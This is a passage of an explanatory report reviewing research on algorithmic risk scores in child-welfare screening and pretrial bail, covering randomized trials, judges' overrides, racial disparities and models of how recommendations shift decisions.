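The teams achieved this without investigating more families or shifting their attention to high-scoring children. They investigated about 30 percent of reports, and access to the score did not detectably change that rate. At each score, the rate was nearly the same whether or not the team could see the score.

Even so, the teams with access seem to have chosen different families. Because the groups were random, the children in each should have faced the same danger on average before any decision. Among children whose cases were closed without an investigation, those in the intervention group later had less harm in their hospital records, by 0.06 standard deviations. This suggests that teams with the score were better at identifying the safer cases, though some families whose cases were closed received other help, and the result falls just short of significance at the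 usual 5 percent level. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children these teams referred to them, at a rate 5 percentage points above the control group's 6 percent. The investigators did not normally see the score.

Among children with below-median scores, teams working without the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. When teams had the score, the rates were similar. The whole sample contained only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

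A score can improve a team's decisions even if the team doesn't follow it more closely. Suppose a team reviews 100 high-scoring children, 20 of whom are in danger, and 100 low-scoring children, 10 of whom are in danger. It investigates 30 from each group whether or not it sees the score. Without the score, it finds 8 of the children in danger in the first group and 4 in the second, compared with 13 and 6 when it has the score.

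| | High-scoring children investigated | Low-scoring children investigated | Endangered children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 18 of 30 |
| With the score | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 11 of 30 |

An analyst who had only the scores and the decisions would conclude that the tool had made no difference.

### Why the score might have helped

Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed. When the score was available, meeting notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

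They also distinguish a child's risk from the good that an investigation would do. A child with a long history may score 20, but another visit might add little if the agency has investigated recently, as it had within the previous year for 30 percent of the highest-scoring children. By law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and cannot investigate a high-scoring child if the allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

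The evidence from the notes is weak. Grimon and Mills used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had access to the score, but the AUC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Their list of words about time also includes "past" and "previous", so the increase in these words could mean that teams wrote more about family history.

Another possible explanation is that seeing any number, whatever its value, prompted teams to think harder about the family's past. Opening the tool was not enough to produce the effect, since control teams opened it too, and children in the intervention group whose scores were temporarily unavailable fared much like the control group. But Grimon and Mills accept that they cannot rule out this explanation, because these comparisons don't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of seeing a number. A trial with a third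 group, whose teams received a short written history and no score, would help to separate the two.

The main results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they could also be due to chance. The increase in injuries found by investigators makes chance less likely, because that measure comes from a different source, but only another trial could settle the question.

The score seemed to matter more in Grimon and Mills's trial than in Douglas County, perhaps because teams saw it earlier in their deliberations. In Douglas County, teams opened the tool after forming a first view, which they then tended to defend. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a team member opened the tool after someone had read the allegation aloud but before the main discussion, so the score could influence which questions the team asked. The two trials differed in many other ways, and neither directly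 tested the effect of this timing.

### Whether teams should have followed the score more closely

High-scoring children were more likely to suffer harm later, so Grimon and Mills examined whether teams should have investigated more of them. They looked at children who scored 20 but whose cases the teams had closed. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above it when they could. A rule requiring an investigation at 20, like the default in Allegheny County, might therefore have helped teams without the score, but would have added much less for teams with it.

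The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have fared slightly worse under this rule than with teams that had the score, though the difference was not statistically significant. If investigations had very large benefits, outcomes would have been about the same. These results are calculated rather than observed, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

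Staff responded more directly to a risk score in Northampton County, where supervisors used it to help decide which child referrals needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals there. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

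Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that risk scores affected decisions about low-risk reports instead. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. Access to the scores reduced investigations of low-risk reports but not of higher-risk ones, and the effect weakened over time. Short trials may therefore overstate a tool's lasting influence on decisions.

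### What a log of final decisions would miss

Two of Douglas County's closed cases had a score of 19 and would look the same if the county had kept only scores and final decisions. In one, caseworkers said the agency had already dealt with the old concerns, which might be a reason to change how the tool treats past investigations. In the other, they thought a boy was not being neglected because he had food and small pieces of soap and had eventually made it home from school. A supervisor could review this disagreement about what counts as neglect, but better data would not resolve it.

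The log would also not show that the score changed the decision in two cases. Both would appear as high scores followed by some form of investigation, just like cases the team had wanted to investigate from the start. It also would not record that one team worried a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score".

Recordings may not capture a team's real reasons. The caseworkers knew that researchers were watching, and people may give reasons that sound better than the ones that moved them. Filming every meeting would also be expensive and intrusive. An agency could recover some of this information more cheaply by having teams enter a provisional decision before they see the score. The log would then show when a team changed its decision after seeing the score, but not why.

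## Bail judges: when departing from the risk score helps and when it harms

In the child-welfare trials, researchers could check for later injuries among all the children, including those whose cases the teams had closed. In bail cases, no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used other judges' decisions to estimate this, which let them test whether overrides made bail decisions more accurate.

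The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, one of the first places in the country to give judges a computed pretrial risk score. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges there decided 37,855 cases. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, who made up about 16 percent of the total. It recommended releasing everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

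The report also included facts that the tool did not use, such as details of the charges, and sometimes a pretrial officer's advice to override the tool. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The law required them to release most defendants while minimising "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

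Judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, including 54 percent of those to detain and 12 percent of those to release. Harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, by 3,784 to 3,142, because far more of the recommendations were to release.

These counts differ from what an override log would contain. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as released if he left jail before trial, and as detained if he stayed because he could not pay bail. Judges had set money bail for 82 percent of the people who left jail despite a recommendation to detain. If a judge set the same bail for two defendants recommended for detention and only one could pay, the judge would be counted as overriding the recommendation for the one who paid and following it for the one who could not.

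### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may depart from the recommendations because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, or because she thinks the tool has ranked the wrong people as risky. Only a disagreement about the ranking tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does.

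Let Y equal 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct if released, and 0 for anyone else. Judge j's misconduct rate, Mⱼ, is the share with Y = 1 among the people she releases. Let s be the score cut-off at which the algorithm would release as many people as she does, and let Mₛ be the share with Y = 1 among everyone who scores s or lower. The effect of her discretion is then

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ.

A positive Δ means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. If she prefers a different release rate but accepts the algorithm's ranking, Δ is zero.

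Comparing a judge with an algorithm is difficult because no one observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose Judge Ortiz hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 128 commit misconduct, a rate of 16 percent. The algorithm would have released the 800 people with the lowest risk scores. Ortiz released 720 of them, and 90 of those 720 committed misconduct. She jailed the other 80. If none of those 80 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 90 out of 800, or about 11 percent. If all of them would have, it would be 170 out of 800, or about 21 percent. Ortiz's 16 percent falls between the two, so her records cannot show whether she beat the algorithm.

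The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge each person gets is close to random. With this quasi-random assignment, one judge's low-scoring defendants should be about as risky on average as another's, so one judge's releases can provide evidence about people whom another judge jailed.

Suppose Judge Hall also hears 1,000 cases and is stricter with low-scoring defendants. He releases 640 of his 800, or 80 percent, and 10 percent of those he releases commit misconduct. Ortiz released 90 percent of hers, and 12.5 percent of those committed misconduct. If the misconduct rate keeps rising in a straight line with the release rate, a judge who released all 800 would see 15 percent of them, or 120 people, commit misconduct. The defendants Ortiz released account for 90 of those 120, so the other 30 must be among the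 80 she jailed.

| Defendants | Number | Would commit misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by Ortiz and by the algorithm | 720 | 90 | 12.5% |
| Released only by Ortiz | 80 | 38 | 47.5% |
| Released only by the algorithm | 80 | 30 (estimated) | 37.5% |
| All released by Ortiz | 800 | 128 | 16% |
| All released by the algorithm | 800 | 120 | 15% |

Here Δ is 1 percentage point. Ortiz swapped 80 low-scoring people for 80 high-scoring ones, and the swap added eight cases of misconduct.

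In the real study, Angelova and colleagues fitted a line through all 62 judges and repeated the exercise at different cut-offs to cover the range of release rates in the data. They corrected for chance variation, which is large for judges with few cases, before estimating how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

The estimate depends partly on extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent. At the lower scores this takes little extrapolation, because at least one judge usually released everyone. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and used only best and worst cases, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

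### How many judges beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues' main estimate is that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10 percent did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The split is the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants. If both figures are right, detained defendants were on average less risky than released ones.

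This claim is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The margin of error around 14.7 percent runs from about 12.7 to 16.7, which includes the rate for released defendants. The share of judges who did worse than chance was 41 percent in one alternative analysis and 92 percent in another, and it fell to 20 percent when the researchers counted only missed court dates. But about three-quarters or more of judges did worse than the algorithm in every analysis that used the random assignment.

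The city's tool was a simple points system, so it was not an especially demanding benchmark. When Angelova and colleagues instead compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided the 62 into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. The high-skill group included any judge with less than a 90 percent estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did do worse. This group handled about a fifth of the cases and had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

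Some of that gap must be luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes that they then compared. But a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was 1 point worse relative to the algorithm, based on the first half of her cases, was still about 0.7 points worse on average in the second half. Even so, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for a court to use in deciding who should be allowed to override.

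The override rate would not help the court either, since high-skill judges overrode about as often as low-skill ones. Experience, political party and a law degree also did not reliably predict performance. The only clear result among eight characteristics was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered the characteristics together.

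High-skill and low-skill judges also treated the facts in the tool similarly. Both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score, even though the score already counted that status. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. Both imitations did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

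The researchers conclude that the groups differed mainly in how they used private information, meaning anything the judge knew that the tool did not. Consistent with this, low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive of misconduct, and less wary of aggravating factors noted by pretrial officers, which were predictive. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the high-skill ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

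Low-skill judges also seemed to react more to alarming news. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates soon recovered, and misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall, so the judges had probably not learned anything useful about risk.

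It is less clear what the high-skill judges knew. A model that included the extra facts from the reports, such as homelessness and a missing phone number, accounted for no more than about 0.1 of their 1.5-point advantage. This is odd because judges in this court rarely learned much at the hearing. The high-skill judges may have noticed details or combinations of facts that the researchers could not code.

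High-skill judges may also have set better conditions for release. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, 13 points more likely to require supervision and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the defendants they released would have lower misconduct rates even if the judges were no better at predicting who was risky. Their results would then be a reason to copy their release conditions, but a weaker reason to trust their choice of whom to release. Comparing misconduct rates cannot show how much of the difference comes from the conditions and how much from better prediction.

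### New York City's unused recommendations

New York City's pretrial assessment tool recommends release far more often than judges grant it. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a study from the Data Collaborative for Justice, examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023.

Before each arraignment, staff from the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview the defendant and score him from 0 to 25 on seven factors. A higher score means he is more likely to attend court, which is the only outcome the tool predicts. The tool may recommend release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return, without bail or supervision. It may instead recommend against this or advise the judge to consider all options.

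| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges followed that recommendation | Judges followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always agreed with the tool when it recommended against release on recognizance, but often departed from it when it recommended release. When the tool recommended release for people charged with violent felonies, judges departed by ordering supervised release for 29 percent and by setting bail or ordering detention for 41 percent. Supervised release would count as agreement in the mid-Atlantic study, so the override rates in the two places are not comparable.

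The Criminal Justice Agency checked the tool against cases from 2022 and 2023. Among people whom the tool had recommended for release and the courts had released, 90 percent attended every court date, as did 92 percent of those charged with violent felonies. These rates suggest that the tool does not overestimate how likely people are to attend court, which could have explained a large gap between its recommendations and the courts' decisions.

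These percentages cover only people who were released, so selective labels are a problem here too. But judges would have to be very good at predicting who would miss court for the missing data to justify their decisions. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people charged with violent felonies. At the city's rates, judges release 59 without bail. Suppose also that 92 percent of those 59 attend every court date, the other 41 all stay in jail, and those 41 would have missed court three times as often as the people released. If judges had released all 100, about 85 would still have attended every date.

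### Factors counted twice

The pattern of departures also suggests that the main fault lies in how judges make decisions. Among people whom the tool recommended for release, judges were less likely to release those with past warrants, recent convictions, a pending case or no current address. The tool already subtracts points for a poor record or unstable housing, so judges seem to be counting these factors twice, much as federal probation officers did.

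Goh and colleagues may overstate this somewhat. A recommendation of release covers every score from 19 to 25, and people who score 19 are less likely to attend court than people who score 25. A judge who was stricter with someone who scored 19 might have been considering the exact score as well as the recommendation. The analysis adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and demographics, but it does not list the exact score among its variables.

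In the agency's check, 96 percent of people with a perfect score of 25 attended every court date. Yet judges granted release on recognizance to only 39 percent of people with that score who were charged with violent felonies. Finer use of the score cannot explain this low rate. People with a 25 should have lost no points for their record or housing, so judges were presumably responding to the charge.

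The tool also adjusts for the charge, making its recommendation stricter when someone with a borderline score (12 to 18) is charged with a violent felony. This is arguably a fault, since people charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court. But correcting it would make the tool recommend release more often, which would probably widen the gap between its recommendations and the judges' decisions.

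Judges' departures also created a racial gap that was not in the recommendations. Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77 percent of white defendants. Judges followed those recommendations for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44 percent of Black defendants, 39 percent of Hispanic defendants and 29 percent of white defendants.

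Judges followed the recommendation at different rates for Black and white defendants, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 when Goh and colleagues adjusted for other factors. This suggests that differences in factors such as charges, criminal history and housing explain about half of the gap. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias or facts missing from the data, which grouped charges into broad types and omitted the prosecutor's bail request.

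The audit cannot show how many judges considered the recommendation at all. They may have formed their own view from the charge and the criminal record, and agreed with the tool only by coincidence. This is plausible, since *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

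New York's judges gave warrants and housing more weight than the attendance data justify, even if they never looked at the score and so were not counting anything twice. The remedy might differ, though, because judges who misunderstand the score need to know what it already includes, while those who do not read it before deciding need a reason to do so. Goh and colleagues recommend training and regular feedback, which could help in either case.

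### What happens when judges comply more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) directly compares outcomes under judges who often follow release recommendations with outcomes under those who seldom do, which neither earlier study does. The study, for RAND, a US research organisation, found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

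Judges with high compliance released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low compliance, but the recidivism rate among all defendants assigned to each group was no different. Counting all assigned defendants matters because equal rates among only those released could still mean more new offences in total for the high-compliance judges, who released more people. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who complied more.

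Anwar and colleagues conclude that less compliant judges could release more people without affecting public safety if they followed recommendations more often. That is plausible, but it assumes that more and less compliant judges received similar defendants. The area a judge represents was one predictor of compliance, so the assumption needs checking. A finding of no difference could also miss a small increase in offending.

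The result fits a less prominent finding from the mid-Atlantic city. There, judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates among those they released. Stricter judges should have had lower rates if they had been jailing the riskiest defendants. The judges RAND studied also seem to have made mistakes similar to those in New York. When they departed from a recommendation, it was often because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did.

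### Aims that the score leaves out

The judges' best defence is that they may pursue lawful aims that the score omits. If a tool predicts only court attendance and a judge jails someone to protect a witness, an audit will count her decision as an error even if it was right. The strength of this defence varies between studies because the law and the measured outcomes differ.

It is weakest in the mid-Atlantic city. The law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues measured both kinds. Most judges did worse than the algorithm even when the researchers allowed that judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates. The share was 94 percent when they counted only arrests for new violent crimes, and 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

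Angelova and colleagues also considered whether less accurate judges were giving up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. That seems unlikely, since more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. Some judges may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home with her children. Results were similar across groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, but this would not reveal every private aim. A judge who pursued such an aim would in any case be going beyond what the law allowed. The researchers accept that their method would be harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh several aims.

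New York's law gives the objection more support. Judges there may not jail people because of a perceived danger to the public, and their decisions must aim to secure return to court. But the law also requires them to consider certain factors, some of which are not in the tool. In 2022, the state extended three of these to all cases: past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the alleged offence involved serious harm. A judge could reasonably think that these factors are meant to affect the decision. In cases with firearm or weapons charges, judges followed only 11 percent of release recommendations.

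The timing suggests that the 2022 change explains little of the overall gap. In violent felony cases, judges followed only 33 percent of release recommendations at the end of 2020 and 31 percent in 2021, before the change, and 30 percent in 2023. Aims the tool omits also can't easily explain why judges gave extra weight to warrants and housing, because the tool includes both to help predict attendance.

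Differences between boroughs also weaken the defence. All five apply the same state law, but in nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72 percent of release recommendations in the Bronx and only about 40 percent in Manhattan and Staten Island. Across all charges, Bronx judges were still 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a release recommendation after adjustment for charges, criminal history and other recorded factors. District attorneys' differing policies may account for some of this, but those policies are not the judges' own aims and would not change a defendant's likelihood of missing court.

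RAND's report tests whether less compliant judges improved public safety, the aim people most often cite for keeping someone in jail. If these judges were protecting the public from dangers the tool missed, fewer of their defendants should have reoffended. The recidivism figures show no sign of this, but they don't show whether strictness served other aims, such as protecting a particular victim or securing attendance at trial.

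Some aims that influence judges, such as avoiding blame, may not be lawful grounds for detention. A judge may face public criticism if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but few people will notice if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A report from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in two states had barely reduced incarceration of low-risk offenders, even though the tools recommended reducing it, and discussed how to change judges' incentives. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient in marginal cases, perhaps because the recommendations gave them some protection from blame.

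Judges can also use a score to defend a strict decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts. These judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive measures, while under pressure to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny. If judges cited the score when it favoured detention and disregarded it when it favoured release, the resulting figures would look much like New York's for violent felonies, where judges followed 96 percent of recommendations against release on recognizance and 30 percent of recommendations for it.

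## Showing recommendations, confidence and alternatives: what changes decisions

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changes judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Judges there could already hear each defendant's risk level when a state law added a recommendation based on that level in June 2011. Albright used the change to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

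### Kentucky: the same risk level, with a recommendation added

Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer described the case to a judge by phone. The officer had scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history, but told the judge only whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge set bail within a few minutes. After the law changed, these calls also included a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough.

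Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring formula stayed the same. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the share for high-risk defendants.

This estimate may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and doing so had been optional. Albright estimated how often they had already done so by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The "low" label raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

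Albright then compared people just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it. The recommendation accounts for at least 4.6 points of this 6.2-point increase, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the levels. Only 16 percent of people just above the boundary avoided money bail, so the recommendation made leniency 30 to 40 percent more likely in these marginal cases. That range understates the uncertainty because it leaves out chance variation, and the data include less than three months from before the law.

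A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so judges could have learned very little about them from the label "low risk". Judges had already spared 66 percent of this group money bail, and that share still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Even after the law, judges set money bail for roughly half of the people for whom it recommended none. An override log would have shown a very high override rate, and a reader might have concluded that judges were ignoring the law. Only the comparison with earlier decisions shows how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions.

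### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky, though they should have made almost no difference if they worked only by informing judges about risk. Albright's explanation is that they made a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error, but if the judge followed a recommendation, some of the blame falls on the Kentucky legislature, which wrote it.

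Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if she doesn't require money. She rates the harm to her reputation if that happens at 100, so leniency has an expected harm of 20. Money bail has an expected harm of 15, because she may face criticism for jailing someone who cannot pay, so she sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces the harm from a visible mistake to 70, the expected harm of leniency falls to 14, and she releases him even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

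Albright supports this with a few anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney's office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. The district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for the Kentucky result, but Albright didn't measure it directly. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Either explanation would also account for a recommendation changing decisions without adding information. But the explanations would have different implications in other settings, because a recommendation from a software company carries less authority than one in a statute.

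### Dane County: more agreement, no clear improvement

Kentucky's data show that a recommendation can change decisions, but may not improve them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether judges decide better when they see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial worked.

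From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed scores for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime, the criminal history and age behind those scores, and an overall recommendation. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes also heard about the person's job and family. The judge then chose between a "signature bond", which is a written promise to return, and cash bail. The research papers call these officials judges, but they were court commissioners. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that they did not have to follow the PSA.

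Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. Because staff calculated the recommendation for everyone, the researchers could count how often judges' decisions differed from it, even when the judges had not seen it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
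| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All departures | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because judges followed the recommendation more often both when it favoured cash bail and when it didn't, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Compliance figures can overstate a recommendation's influence. Judges agreed with 70 percent of recommendations they had never seen (left-hand column), so most of the 76 percent agreement among those who saw them would probably have happened anyway.

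Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if it gives a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on one, or cash bail to someone who would not. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the trial design offers a way around this. Random assignment makes the cases with and without the printout alike, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the printout give signature bonds to more of these people, they must impose cash bail on correspondingly fewer of them.

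In Imai and colleagues' data on new crime, for example, 52.4 percent of defendants without the PSA received a signature bond and committed no new crime, and 22.4 percent received one and committed a new crime. With the PSA, the figures were 53.1 and 21.3 percent. Both changes are improvements, and together they reduce the error rate by a little under 2 percentage points. The same calculation for missed court dates gives an increase of a little under 1 point. With so few cases, chance could easily move either result by 7 points.

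Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and found no statistically significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw counts suggest more caution, since a modest improvement or harm would be hard to detect in a sample of this size.

One reason the PSA didn't help may be that its recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions and would have produced more errors if followed automatically. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would have widened an existing gender gap. They found little effect on racial differences.

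The comparison may also understate the tool's influence. The same judges saw the PSA in half of their cases, so they could have learned which factors raise or lower its scores and applied that knowledge in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases and trial design can alter the estimated effect.

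These results come from the first year of cases. In January 2020, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody without waiting for the remaining results, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), came out four years later, so the interim figures should not be treated as the trial's final results.

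### When departing from advice has its own cost

A judge may follow a recommendation more closely than its accuracy justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this by adding one assumption to the usual theory of decisions, that a mistake hurts the decision-maker more if she made it against the system's advice. The extra harm might come from an audit, a lawsuit or bad publicity, or from the ordinary tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

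In their model, a judge chooses between a safe action (detain) and a risky one (release). Let a be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and b the cost of releasing someone who does. If p is the probability of trouble, releasing costs pb on average and detaining costs (1 − p)a. The judge should therefore release whenever

p ≤ a/(a + b).

With a = 1 and b = 3, she should release anyone whose risk is 25 percent or lower. Now suppose the system recommends detention and an error against that advice carries an extra cost d. She releases only if

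p ≤ a/(a + b + d).

With d = 2, the limit falls to about 17 percent. If she puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent after considering everything, including the recommendation, she detains him to protect herself, even though he should go free.

The recommendation here gives the judge useful information, but it also does harm by shifting her decision threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the harm can outweigh the benefit, so that a judge would do better with no recommendation. The distortion matters most in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the answer has no error to fear and can override freely.

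The model also allows for an extra penalty when a judge detains someone against advice to release, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in practice, because nobody sees how a person jailed needlessly would have behaved outside. The Kentucky result fits this slightly awkwardly, since recommendations there had a large effect in the lenient direction. Albright's account explains the result better. The recommendation made leniency safer for judges, who had never risked much by being strict.

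One remedy is to recommend the safe action less often than the system would choose it on its own. Another is to add a neutral answer, such as "no recommendation", for cases where the system is unsure. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the system each know half of what determines the outcome. Without the extra loss, the best design recommends release for the third of cases the system rates safest, detention for the third it rates riskiest, and makes no recommendation for the middle third. As the extra loss grows, the system should recommend detention less often.

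The case for withholding a recommendation depends on whether decision-makers really face an extra penalty for departing from one. If judges used a risk score only as information, hiding it would just make their decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that nobody is blamed for departing from a neutral answer. That seems reasonable, although staff might learn to read a blank space as a warning.

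### Recommending only where people are likely to be wrong

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that when a person makes the final decision, a system should concentrate on cases where the person would probably go wrong and would take advice, because a recommendation has value only if it changes a decision. Most designers instead build a system to give the answer that would be best if everyone followed it.

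They had reason to look for a new approach, because a 2021 review they cite, by Hemmer and colleagues, found that people with an algorithm's help outperformed both the unaided person and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles. Those studies predate today's AI systems, but the difficulty of combining two imperfect judgements doesn't depend on the type of system.

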